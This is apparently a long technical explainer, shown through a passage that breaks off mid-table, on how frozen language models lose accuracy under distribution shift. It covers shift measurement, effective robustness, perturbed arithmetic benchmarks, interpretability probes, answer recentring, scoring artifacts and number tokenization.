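# Robustness of frozen language models to distribution shift without fine-tuning

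## What does distribution shift mean for a model whose weights cannot change?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, or parameters, which are billions of numbers that its developers set by training it on a large amount of text. A frozen model is a trained model whose weights do not change for the task or data at hand. Most people use frozen models, through a chat window or a paid interface that gives no access to the weights. Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it is used on. A developer with access to the weights can respond to a shift by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on the new kind of data. The user of a frozen model can change only the input, the sampling and the handling of the outputs.

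Before a model processes any text, a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, pieces that are often a word fragment or a few digits long. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the tokens that come before. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of these:

P(s₁, …, sₙ) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × … × P(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

Training adjusts the weights to make this product as large as possible over the training text. To use the model, someone supplies an opening text, called the prompt. The program randomly draws the next token according to the model's probabilities, which is called sampling, then appends it to the text and repeats. The same prompt can therefore produce different continuations.

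A frozen language model can forecast a time series because numbers can be written as text. If the prompt contains the series 25, 27, 29, the model's continuation serves as the prediction. *Enhancing Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasting in Off-the-Shelf LLMs* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the probability of the next value is approximately the probability of the tokens that spell it. The paper's own proposal is to add random noise to the series before forecasting.

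A model with fixed weights can still change its behaviour in response to its prompt. Suppose a prompt contains the pairs 1→3, 2→5, 3→7 and then 4→?. A model that answers 9 has picked up a rule from the prompt, and it loses the rule when the prompt is gone. This is called in-context learning, which Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, define as conditioning a model on one or more examples at the time of use, without updating any parameters. In forecasting, the history of the series serves as the examples. A frozen model can therefore adapt to new data if the prompt shows what is new and training has left the model able to use it. The second condition does not always hold. Demir and Doğan (2025), in *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift*,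 note that in-context learning itself can fail sharply when the test data differ from the training data.

### Changes in the inputs and changes in the answers

The joint distribution of an input X and its correct answer Y is the product of P(X), how often each input occurs, and P(Y|X), the distribution of answers for a given input. Michel (2021), in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing*, classifies shifts by which of these two factors changes.

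In covariate shift, only P(X) changes. Michel's example is a translation system trained mostly on news articles that now receives social media comments. Slang and misspellings are now common, but the correct French translation of a given English sentence has not changed. In concept shift, P(X) stays the same and P(Y|X) changes. For example, some speakers use the word "queer" as an insult and others as a reclaimed name, so a filter for abusive comments needs to label the same comment differently depending on who wrote it.

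When the weights are frozen, the type of shift affects which changes to the prompt can help. Under covariate shift, the relation the model learned is still correct, but the model has to apply it to inputs in an unfamiliar form. Rewriting those inputs in a more familiar form might help. That doesn't work under concept shift, because the learned relation is out of date and the prompt has to supply the new one. Michel gives the extreme case of a yes-or-no task in which every label flips. The inputs look exactly as before, and a model that had mastered the old task would get every answer wrong.

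What counts as a shift is less obvious with in-context learning, because a new task in the prompt is normal. Demir and Doğan study a simple case, linear regression, where each prompt lists pairs generated by y = w·x + ε and the model must predict y for one more x. The hidden coefficients w differ from prompt to prompt even in training, so the model must always infer them from the pairs. A shift occurs when the distribution of the inputs x, the coefficients w or the noise ε differs from the one in training.

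Time series can also drift, meaning that the process changes while the series is running. If a bakery that sells about 20 loaves a day moves to a busier street and then sells about 200, the level of the inputs has changed, though the weekly pattern may well survive. Drift can also change P(Y|X). If sales of 20, 22, 24 used to lead to 26, but a smaller oven now caps output at 24, the same history has a different continuation. Yin and colleagues write a series as xₜ = f(t) + εₜ, an underlying signal plus random fluctuation, so drift is a change in the form of f or in the size of ε. After drift, the earlier part of the prompt describes a process that has ended. Drift within a series is separate from shift relative to the training data. If the training data contained many abrupt jumps, another jump may not be unusual relative to that data.

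Even more things can shift for general-purpose models. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, includes new dialects, new laws, new software tools and longer contexts among them, and treats the scoring rule as part of the distribution.

### Measuring a shift from undisclosed data

Measuring a shift requires knowing both the training and deployment distributions, but outsiders don't know the training distribution of most language models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) places training data among the topics on which developers disclose least. The average transparency score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, although the indicators and the set of companies also changed. Models with downloadable weights have the same problem. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen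 notable open releases and found none that came with the data recipe that the standard definition of open source asks for. California and the European Union now require summaries of training data, but *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) finds the early ones vague. OpenAI's summary lists public internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and human-labelled and user data, which is too general to show whether a particular record of electricity demand was in the training set.

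Even with full disclosure of the training data, shift would be hard to measure because, as Michel points out, there is no agreed distance between two sentences, and so none between two bodies of text. Researchers use substitute measures. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, compared groups of real prompts from WildChat, a collection of about a million queries to OpenAI's models. Their preferred measure, MAUVE, converts texts to numerical vectors and scores the overlap between two collections, with values near 0 indicating a strong shift. It averaged 0.54 between earlier and later prompts and 0.05 between prompts from different places. They could make the comparison because they had fine-tuned their own models on one group of prompts and so knew that part of the training data. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026)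 trains a small model from scratch on machine-written children's stories that should contain no typos, so any typo in a test story is new to the model. Someone renting a commercial model cannot use either method.

What remains are proxies, and the commonest is perplexity, a measure of how improbable a model finds a text. For a text of N tokens u₁ … u_N it is

PPL = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log P(uᵢ | u₁, …, uᵢ₋₁) )

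Perplexity is higher when a model gives a text's tokens lower probability. If every token gets a probability of 1/50, for example, the perplexity is 50. Perplexity can serve as a proxy for how far a text is from the training data, because a model that fits its training data well should assign low probability to text unlike that data. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested this proxy with OLMo, a family of models with public training data. A statement's perplexity correlated strongly with how often its word sequences occurred in the training corpus, which is good evidence for the proxy, at least for short factual statements.

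The same study also found that a text can have ordinary perplexity and still give the model trouble. Haller and colleagues measured how well a small classifier could tell true statements from false ones using the model's internal activity. When the statements had typos, stray punctuation or odd word order, the classifier separated them less well as perplexity rose. Translating them into French or Spanish hardly raised perplexity but damaged the separation more.

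With numerical data, high perplexity may mean that a series is unfamiliar, or only that it is unpredictable. A string of fair random digits, one to a token, has an average perplexity of at least 10 for any model, even one trained only on random digits. Calculating perplexity also requires the model's token probabilities, which providers do not always expose. *Prompt PerturbAItions* (2026), a study of edited prompts, is missing some results for closed models because their token probabilities were unavailable.

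Another proxy for shift is whether the data were recorded after the model's training cutoff, since such data cannot have been in its training set. Researchers use these data mainly to rule out contamination, the presence of test data in the training data. A contaminated model may reproduce an answer from its training data when it appears to predict one, and no company in the index by Wan and colleagues adequately discloses how far its training data overlap with its tests. To avoid this problem, Yin and colleagues tested on, among other things, hourly values of the Dow Jones index from May to July 2025. However, such data can be new to the model but hardly shifted, because one week of share prices looks much like another.

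Researchers can also create a shift by making controlled edits to known test items, such as adding typos or changing the spacing, as *Brittlebench* (2026) does. *AgentPerturb* (2026), which tests models on multi-step tasks, pairs each clean task with versions that differ from it in only one respect, so any difference in performance within a pair comes from that change. Results are harder to compare across studies because each tends to use its own edits, so *perturber* (2026) offers a standard catalogue of 68 edits. An edit may also disrupt wording that the model had memorised, in which case the drop in score reflects both fragility and the lost benefit of memorisation.

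Artificial edits may also be a poor substitute for natural shifts. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 image classifiers under 213 conditions and found that robustness to artificial changes was at most a weak predictor of robustness to natural variation in photographs. This result applies to text only by analogy, but it is a reason to be cautious about generalizing from a typo test.

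### Robustness apart from accuracy

A model that scores higher on shifted data may be more accurate overall, not more robust to the shift. Taori and colleagues illustrate this with two models. Model A scores 0.80 on the standard test and 0.75 on the shifted one, while Model B scores 0.90 and 0.76. B scores higher on both tests, but its accuracy drops by 14 percentage points, compared with 5 for A.

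Their remedy is effective robustness, the accuracy on shifted data beyond what the standard accuracy would lead one to expect:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is the accuracy of model f on the standard test, acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted test, and β is a baseline curve fitted to many ordinary models. The curve is usually a straight line when both accuracies are on a logit scale, which is the logarithm of the odds of a right answer. Suppose, for illustration, that the shift halves those odds for ordinary models. Model A scores 0.80 on the standard test, or odds of 4 to 1, so its baseline on the shifted test is 2 to 1, or 0.667. Model B scores 0.90, or 9 to 1, so its baseline is 4.5 to 1, or 0.818. Their actual accuracies on the shifted test are 0.75 and 0.76, so ρ(A) = 0.75 − 0.667 = +0.083 and ρ(B) = 0.76 − 0.818 = −0.058. A is more robust than ordinary models with the same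 standard accuracy, and B is less robust.

A remedy can raise ρ while lowering accuracy on both the original and the shifted data, so a positive ρ is not enough to make it worth using. Taori and colleagues therefore also measure relative robustness, which is the accuracy on shifted data with the remedy minus the accuracy without it. Papers that propose a remedy often report only relative robustness, so it is unclear whether the remedy protects against shift or improves results everywhere.

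The choice of standard test can change which model looks more robust. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared image models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC. The YFCC models looked more robust when ImageNet was the standard test, but the order reversed with a YFCC test. Models score lower on a standard test that does not match their training data, which lowers the accuracy expected of them under shift and makes them look more robust. Shi and colleagues correct for this by fitting the baseline to several standard tests, one for each training distribution, which requires knowing those distributions.

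The best-known result for frozen language models comes from Awadalla and colleagues, who tested more than 350 question-answering models on the Wikipedia-based dataset SQuAD and on 15 other datasets that represented distribution shift. At a given SQuAD score, models used without weight updates did much better on the shifted datasets than fine-tuned models did. But the fine-tuned models had trained on SQuAD, while the others had seen at most a few examples from it, which is the kind of mismatch that Shi and colleagues warn about. The best fine-tuned model did about as well on the shifted datasets as the best model using in-context learning and scored more than 10 points higher on SQuAD, so frozen models may appear robust partly because they score lower on SQuAD.

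### Zero-shot forecasts and their errors

In general use, a zero-shot model does a task without training on examples of it. Yin and colleagues point out that forecasting papers use the term for two different procedures. In the training-free procedure, researchers put the series into the prompt of an off-the-shelf model. LLMTime, a 2023 method by Gruver and colleagues that writes each value as spaced digits, works this way. In the other, researchers train on dataset A and test on dataset B without further training. The TEST method keeps the language model frozen but trains additional modules around it, so a system can be both "frozen" and "zero-shot" and still have learned a great deal about time series.

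A system trained on dataset A and tested on dataset B faces a shift that includes the one from A to B, which anyone with both datasets can examine, whereas a training-free system faces the shift from the model's undisclosed training text to B. A training-free method may still use the data in a weaker way. Yin and colleagues, for example, update no weights, but they choose the amount of noise by its performance on a validation portion of each dataset.

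Both kinds of paper usually report the same two errors. For a forecast of H steps, with true values yₕ and predictions ŷₕ, the mean absolute error and the mean squared error are

MAE = (1/H) × Σ |yₕ − ŷₕ|

MSE = (1/H) × Σ (yₕ − ŷₕ)²

Lower is better for both MAE and MSE, but the two can rank forecasts differently. Suppose the true values are 10, 12 and 14. A forecast of 11, 12, 10 misses by 1, 0 and 4, for an MAE of 1.67 and an MSE of 5.67. A forecast of 12, 14, 12 misses by 2 each time, for an MAE of 2 and an MSE of 4. The first forecast is better on MAE and the second on MSE, because squaring gives more weight to the single large miss. Both errors also depend on the units of the series, so an average over several datasets means little unless the series share a common scale.

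## How much do frozen models lose on shifted text and reasoning problems, and why?

Arithmetic word problems are a convenient test of how models handle shifted inputs, because researchers can change a problem and still calculate the right answer. Most studies start from GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school-level problems that take two to eight steps to solve. GSM8K is one of the best-known tests of language models, so there is a serious risk of contamination, meaning that its problems were in the models' training data.

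### Changing the names and numbers

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. They filled in each template in 50 ways, making 50 altered test sets that needed the same reasoning as the originals. They tested 25 models with eight worked examples in the prompt. For 21 of the models, the score on the original problems was on the high side of the scores on the altered sets. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. The drop from the original problems to the altered ones was negligible for GPT-4o, one of the strongest models of the time, and larger for several small models.

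Scores also varied from one altered set to another, by more than 12 percentage points for Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. This variation is weak evidence of fragile reasoning, although Mirzadeh and colleagues interpret it that way. If a model has an independent 80% chance of solving each of 100 problems, its score has a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 such scores are typically about 18 points apart. The observed ranges therefore add little information beyond the average accuracy. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* argues more generally that many evaluations lack the statistical rigour to support their conclusions.

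The largest losses came from adding an irrelevant detail. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 190. Both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Phi-3-mini's accuracy fell by more than 65% on problems like this. Mirzadeh and colleagues then added to the prompt eight solved versions of the same problem that left out the irrelevant detail. This didn't restore the stronger models' accuracy, although some weaker ones improved a lot.

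A smaller change is to keep the quantities and alter only how the problem expresses them. Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, paired 677 GSM8K problems with altered versions that have the same answer. In 341 pairs they replaced the characters' names. In the other 336 they rewrote the numbers, so that "$5" became "5 dollars" and "60%" became "60 percent", which changes the tokens the model reads but not the amounts. They then counted flips:

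flip(q, q′) = 1 if f(q) = a* and f(q′) ≠ a*, and 0 otherwise

Here q is the original problem, q′ is the altered one, f is the model's answer and a* is the correct answer. A flip is a pair in which the model solves the original problem but fails the altered one. The flip rate is the share of all pairs that are flips.

| Model | All pairs | New names | New number format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 45.1% | 27.3% | 63.1% |
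| Llama-3-8B | 33.5% | 23.5% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.8% | 18.2% | 39.6% |

The flip rate can overstate the loss of accuracy because it counts problems that go from right to wrong but ignores those that go from wrong to right. Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 original problems. After the change, it fails 20 of those 80 but solves 10 of the 20 it used to fail. Its flip rate is 20%, but its accuracy has dropped by only 10 points. Even a harmless change will produce some flips in both directions on problems the model can only just solve.

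This can't explain the highest figure in the table, though. A flip rate of 63.1% means that Mistral-7B solved at least 63.1% of the original problems and at most 36.9% of the altered ones. Its accuracy therefore fell by at least 26 points, which is a very large loss for changing "$5" to "5 dollars".

Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026), in *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*, tested larger models and changed the quantities themselves. They automated the work that Mirzadeh and colleagues had done with templates. In one GSM8K problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the question is how many she sells altogether. The procedure has four steps:

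1. A language model writes the solution as a formula, here *april + april / divisor*. A program checks that the original values give the known answer: 48 + 48/2 = 72.
2. The language model lists which values may change and under what conditions. The number of clips in April, for example, must stay a whole number.
3. The language model proposes new values, such as 30 and 5, and the program calculates the new answer from the same formula: 30 + 30/5 = 36.
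4. The language model lists the phrases that need to change, and the program replaces them. "Half as many" becomes "a fifth as many".

An automatic audit then discards problems whose text and new answer don't seem to match. Barker and colleagues started only from problems that one model, GPT-OSS (120B), had solved in their original form. These problems came from GSM8K and two collections of shorter, more regular problems, MAWPS and MultiArith.

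| Model | GSM8K, original | GSM8K, new numbers | MAWPS, new numbers | MultiArith, new numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 94.3% | 87.8% | 98.8% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B) | 83.0% | 80.6% | 96.6% | 98.3% |
| Gemma4 (31B) | 81.4% | 74.2% | 98.3% | 98.4% |

Barker and colleagues report their results as drops from 100%, which on GSM8K are 12 points for GPT-OSS, 19 for DeepSeek-R1 and 26 for Gemma4. That baseline is right only for GPT-OSS, because the other two models had not solved all of the original problems. Gemma4 solved 1,627 of the full 2,000 problems, so it solved at most 86% of the 1,885 that GPT-OSS solved. If the altered problems are typical of those 1,885, at least 14 of Gemma4's 26 points are errors it would also have made on the original problems. The drop for GPT-OSS may also be overstated, since a model that solves a problem once can fail it on a second try. Running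 the unaltered problems again would have shown how often that happens.

The small losses on MAWPS and MultiArith suggest that the models can do the arithmetic with new numbers, at least in short problems. GSM8K problems are longer and more varied, which gives a model more chances to go wrong. They are also harder to alter correctly, and only 39% of them passed the procedure and the audit, compared with 94% for MAWPS and 96% for MultiArith. Some faulty problems may still have passed, and a model could be marked wrong on those for a correct answer.

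### What happens inside the model

Han and colleagues also looked for where in the models an altered problem leads to a different answer. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, 32 in Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B and 28 in Qwen2.5-7B. Each layer updates every token's hidden state, which is a list of numbers, and the model calculates the probabilities of the next token from the hidden state after the last layer. The logit lens applies that calculation to the earlier layers too, which shows the most probable next token according to each layer's hidden state.

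Han and colleagues used the logit lens to find the first layer at which a model favoured different tokens for the original and altered problems. In Mistral-7B, this was layer 9.1 on average for pairs that flipped and layer 11.6 for pairs that didn't. The gap was also about two layers in the other two models. An early difference has more layers in which to grow, and in Mistral-7B the difference grew much more in flipped pairs than in stable ones. But the growth predicted individual flips poorly, with a best result of 0.679 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

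They then tried to undo the errors with activation patching, running the altered problem through the model but, at one layer, replacing the hidden states of the tokens that differed with those from the original problem. If the model now gives the right answer, the error must depend on what those hidden states contain at that layer. Patching at some layer corrected 43 of 60 flips in Llama-3-8B, but only 3 of 60 in Mistral-7B and none in Qwen2.5-7B. The errors in Llama-3-8B therefore have a fairly definite location, while those in the other two models seem to be spread over many layers. Because patching is an intervention, this is causal evidence about where the errors arise, but it doesn't explain why training left the models sensitive to the number format.

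Knowing the location helped only a little in repairing the errors. Han and colleagues left the weights unchanged and added a fixed correction to the hidden states, equal to the average difference between the hidden states for original and altered problems. This repaired 12.2% of the flips in Llama-3-8B, 7.2% in Qwen2.5-7B and 5.2% in Mistral-7B. Fine-tuning selected layers did no better. The correction also requires access to the hidden states, which users of commercial models don't have.

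Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, looked for a more general sign that a model is handling unfamiliar input. They measured how sparse the last hidden state is, meaning how far a few large numbers dominate it. Their main measure is

S(h) = (sum of hᵢ² over the largest k% of entries) / (sum of hᵢ² over all entries)

where h is the hidden state of the last token of the prompt after the last layer. Take a hidden state with ten entries, one equal to 3 and nine equal to 1. With k = 10, S is 9/18, or 0.5. If all ten entries were equal, S would be 0.1. Real hidden states have thousands of entries.

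In their experiments on existing models, Jin and colleagues varied the difficulty of the input, because the training data are undisclosed and so nobody can measure the shift directly. They used harder mathematics problems, more wrong options in multiple-choice questions, passages that contradict what the model learned in training, and longer texts. In all four cases the last hidden state became sparser on average as the task got harder.

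The relationship is noisy for individual inputs. On 10,000 problems from the mathematics dataset DeepMath-103K, the correlation between sparsity and difficulty had a p-value below 10⁻¹¹⁷, but with that many problems, a correlation of about 0.23 is enough to produce such a p-value. Sparsity may describe a dataset well and still poorly predict whether a model will get a particular question wrong.

These experiments don't establish whether sparsity causes the errors. In the multiple-choice experiment, sparsity changed when the number of options rose from 10 to 15 and then 20, while the questions stayed the same. But the extra options also made the prompt longer, and in a separate experiment longer texts had sparser hidden states. Testing whether sparsity itself causes errors would require changing the sparsity of a hidden state while keeping the input the same, then checking whether accuracy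 changed.

The same paper has some evidence against a causal role for sparsity. Jin and colleagues trained small models from scratch on artificial facts and rules, then tested them on memorised facts and on unfamiliar combinations of rules. The smallest model's accuracy was 64% on the facts and 31% on the unfamiliar combinations, but the share of S in the top 5% of entries was almost the same, at 26.1% and 26.3%. So a model can fail on unfamiliar input without a visible change in sparsity. In the largest model, sparsity rose early in training while accuracy climbed from about 10% to more than 60%, so greater sparsity can also accompany better performance.

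Jin and colleagues suggest that the hidden states of familiar inputs become denser late in training, while those of unfamiliar inputs don't. On that account, sparsity is a by-product of unfamiliarity, but it might still be a useful signal. They used sparsity to choose worked examples that matched the difficulty of each question. Qwen2.5-7B scored 76.6% on a 500-problem mathematics test with these examples and 75.2% with examples chosen by an existing method, a difference of seven problems.

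### When a model gives the same answer to everything

Some changes to the input remove information that the task needs. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) tested eight large language models on text with all the nouns deleted, all the verbs deleted, or the words shuffled. Most of their tests involve natural language inference, in which the model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. In RTE, one of the datasets, the model decides only whether the premise entails the hypothesis.

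Part of the drop in accuracy had little to do with the missing information and came from the models giving the same answer to almost every item. Qwen3.8-27B gave its most common answer to 51% of the RTE items with the full text, and the same answer to 90% without nouns. For Muse Glimmer 30B, the share was between 96% and 99% on three datasets.

A model can favour one answer overall and still have some ability to tell the items apart. Its score for "yes" may always be the higher one but be higher by less when the right answer is no. Recentring the answer scores recovers this information. It works as follows:

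1. For each item, record the model's log-probability for each possible answer.
2. For each answer, calculate the average of these scores over all items with the same kind of damage.
3. Subtract that average from the answer's score on every item.
4. For each item, choose the answer with the highest remaining score.

Here is an example with three items and made-up scores:

| Item | Yes | No | Raw choice | Yes, recentred | No, recentred | New choice |
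|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.1 | −2.6 | yes | +0.2 | −0.9 | yes |
| B | −0.5 | −1.0 | yes | −0.2 | +0.7 | no |
| C | −0.3 | −1.5 | yes | 0.0 | +0.2 | no |
| Average | −0.3 | −1.7 | | 0 | 0 | |

The raw scores are highest for "yes" on all three items. After recentring, an item gets "yes" only if its "yes" score is high relative to the other items' "yes" scores.

On RTE, deleting the nouns lowered Qwen3.8-27B's raw accuracy by 35.7 points, but its accuracy after recentring fell by only 25.3 points. About 10 points of the apparent loss therefore came from the model's bias towards one answer. This was the largest recovery among the open models. For GPT-4o on MNLI, another inference dataset, recentring reduced the loss from 28.2 to 20.9 points. Recentring made little difference for the OLMo 3 models, which had not collapsed onto one answer, and it slightly increased the smaller model's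 loss on RTE.

Recentring doesn't require knowing the correct answers or changing the weights, so it can be used on some frozen models. It needs a batch of similar items and the model's answer scores, which two of the commercial services in the study didn't supply. It also assumes that the model's average preference for an answer is a bias. In RTE, the correct answer is yes for 131 of the 277 items, so a model that says yes to 90% of them is clearly biased. But on a dataset where 90% of the correct answers were yes, subtracting the average could turn correct answers into wrong ones.

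The models also kept a surprising amount of accuracy on text that people find hard or impossible to judge. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis express this as the share of above-chance performance that survives:

R = 100 × (damaged score − chance) / (clean score − chance)

If a model scores 90% on clean text and 70% with the nouns removed, and chance is 33.3%, then it keeps 65% of its above-chance accuracy (R). With nouns removed, the models that answered directly kept 36% to 70% on MNLI but only 14% to 29% on ANLI, a dataset designed to avoid superficial clues. One model that reasons before answering, Grok 4.7, kept similar shares on both, though it was tested on only 400 items per dataset.

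In 2021 and 2022, Talman and other colleagues found the same resilience in BERT and RoBERTa, older and much smaller models that they fine-tuned for the task. BERT's accuracy on MNLI fell only from 83.7% to 69.8% when the nouns were missing. The new study shows a difference in how the two kinds of model can adapt. When the researchers also removed the nouns from RoBERTa's training data, its accuracy on noun-free text rose from 72.8% to 77.7%. The equivalent for a frozen model is to put noun-free examples in the prompt. This did not help the larger OLMo 3 model adapt, since it kept 72% of its above-chance performance on MNLI with either five noun-free examples or five normal ones.

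### Contamination and scoring

Contamination could distort all these results in either direction. It could exaggerate the drop on altered problems by inflating scores on the originals, and Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest it as one explanation for the high scores on the original GSM8K problems. It could also make a model look more robust than it is, if the model recognises a damaged item and recalls its answer.

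Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested the second possibility. They searched OLMo's public training data for 13-word sequences from the premises, then compared how much accuracy models lost on items with a match and items without one. Of 80 comparisons, 7 showed a clear difference, some in each direction. Chance alone would produce about 4. The search would have missed paraphrased copies, so they also wrote new items from Wikipedia text published after 1 September 2026, which none of the models could have seen.

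Some of the new items imitated the style of MNLI, where the wording of the hypothesis often reveals the answer (contradictions, for example, often contain words such as "not" or "never"). Other items avoided these clues. With nouns removed, all eight models kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style items (50% to 75%) than on the others (37% to 57%). When the researchers kept only the nouns and verbs, which removes the negations, every model they tested this way kept more of its performance on the other items. Memorisation can't explain either result. The models were using clues that survived the damage, so high accuracy on damaged text reflects the dataset more than the models' robustness.

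A separate objection is that much of the fragility comes from how researchers score answers. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, gave seven models the same questions with 12 different wordings of the instructions. They first scored the answers with conventional rules, such as matching the text against the expected answer or picking the multiple-choice option the model rated most probable. Then they had another language model judge whether each written answer meant the same as the correct one.

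On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy under the conventional scoring rule ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the wording, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the language model judged the answers instead, the standard deviation was half a point. Gemma-2 had given correct answers that the rule didn't recognise. A better rule could also fix the problem. On mathematics questions, a program that recognises equivalent formulas gave results about as stable as the judge's.

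This is a strong objection to claims that average accuracy depends heavily on wording, but a weaker one to claims about individual questions. Hua and colleagues had people check the answers to 50 questions from each of six datasets, and only 73% of the questions had the same result, right or wrong, under all 12 wordings. For the mathematics questions, the share was 68%. The models always chose the most probable token, so random sampling did not cause the changes. Average accuracy can stay steady because some answers go from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, but someone who asks a question once sees only one of those answers.

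The objection affects the 2026 studies to different degrees. Han and colleagues count flips in individual answers, which Hua and colleagues also found. However, the models in Han's study had to write the final answer after a row of hash signs, so some of the very high flip rates for number formats could come from wrongly formatted answers. Barker and colleagues acknowledge that some apparent failures may be answers that a model cut short or that their program couldn't read. In the experiments with damaged text, recentring removes the part of the loss that comes from favouring one answer.

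### Current frontier models

Most of the models in these experiments are small or several generations old. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 recent models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture or reversing a string of letters. The questions come in 136 families, each with an original and three variants that change the names, order or layout. Each model answered every question six times.

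The top five models got 96% to 98% of the answers right on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also measured how often a model would get a whole family right if it answered each question four times. If a model answers question j correctly in cⱼ of its six tries, the chance that four tries picked from the six are all correct is C(cⱼ, 4) / C(6, 4), where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose 4 from n. The score for a family is the product over its four questions:

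family score = ∏ⱼ C(cⱼ, 4) / C(6, 4)

The family score is a strict measure. Suppose a model answers three of the four questions correctly all six times and the fourth correctly five times out of six. It gets 23 of 24 answers right (96%), but its family score is 5/15 (33%).

The top five models averaged 86% on this measure, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%. If a model had an independent 97% chance of getting each of the 16 answers right, it would score 61%. The actual scores are higher because errors cluster on certain questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and half from questions on which its answers varied between tries.

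The variants seem to matter. Among the top 12 models, 61% to 85% of the families with any errors had errors on only one of the four questions, so the models usually had the skill but failed to apply it to one version. But different models often failed on the same version. In one family, 15 of the 18 models got the same variant wrong. That variant may simply be harder for models, so the errors may not come from unfamiliar wording. The original questions and the variants were also about equally difficult overall. The test therefore measures consistency across similar questions more than the loss from familiar to unfamiliar ones.

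Most of the remaining errors involve images, and mistakes in visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers. On families of text-only questions, the top nine models scored 83% to 97% even on the strict measure.

Some frozen models make far fewer errors on text questions when they reason more before answering. On families of mathematical and symbolic questions, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 98.3% at its highest reasoning setting and 57.2% at its low setting. Gemini 4 Carbon dropped from 97.5% to 55.1%, although a related model, Gemini 4 Neon, lost less than 2 points. On visual questions, Gemini 4 Carbon lost only 3 points at the low setting.

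Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of a group of earlier models had failed, so the results don't show how often the 18 tested models fail on everyday questions. Nearly all of the 18 came out after the questions were collected, so the selection didn't target them directly, but it does make comparisons with older models less certain. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol, from the previous generation, scored 54.2% on the strict measure, far below GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol was not in the group used to select the questions, but its close relative GPT-5.5 was.

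The kinds of shift that cause errors have also changed. In 2022, Awadalla and colleagues compared frozen and fine-tuned models on unfamiliar question sets. In 2024, adding an irrelevant sentence to a school arithmetic problem could make a model get it wrong. The best models now solve simple text problems very reliably when they reason first, but some of the older problem remains. In 8% of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues examined, the model had solved the well-known version of a puzzle and missed the detail that made this one different, or had accepted a false premise in the question.

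## How does the way numbers are written change what a frozen model does with them?

When "$5" became "5 dollars", some of the small models in the previous section failed problems they could otherwise solve. A forecasting prompt consists almost entirely of numbers, so the way they are written could matter even more. Number format is also one of the few things that the user of a frozen model can choose freely.

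### How tokenizers split numbers

Developers usually build a tokenizer with byte-pair encoding, which starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair in a large body of text into a new token. Whether a string gets its own token therefore depends on how common it is, not on what it means. GPT-3's tokenizer, for example, has a token for 710 but not for 711 (Singh and Strouse, *Tokenization counts*, 2024). It builds 711 from shorter pieces, so the two numbers share no token even though they differ by only one. The model receives tokens, not digits, so it can treat 710 as close to 711 only if it learned to do so in training.

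Longer numbers split just as unevenly. In *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters*, Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2023) give the example of 42235630, which GPT-3's tokenizer cuts into 422, 35 and 630. Changing one digit can produce a completely different split.

Many later tokenizers follow a fixed rule for splitting numbers. Some give every digit its own token. Others have a token for every number of up to three digits and split longer numbers into groups of three, starting from the left. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) lists the Qwen models as using single digits, and newer Llama models and OpenAI's recent open models as using groups of up to three. Among commercial models, *1,729 vs. १७२९* (Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro uses single digits and GPT-4o uses groups of up to three.

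A fixed rule can still separate neighbouring values. Here is how three numbers split, with a broken bar between tokens:

| Number | Single digits | Threes from the left | Threes from the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 999 | 9 ¦ 9 ¦ 9 | 999 | 999 |
| 1000 | 1 ¦ 0 ¦ 0 ¦ 0 | 100 ¦ 0 | 1 ¦ 000 |
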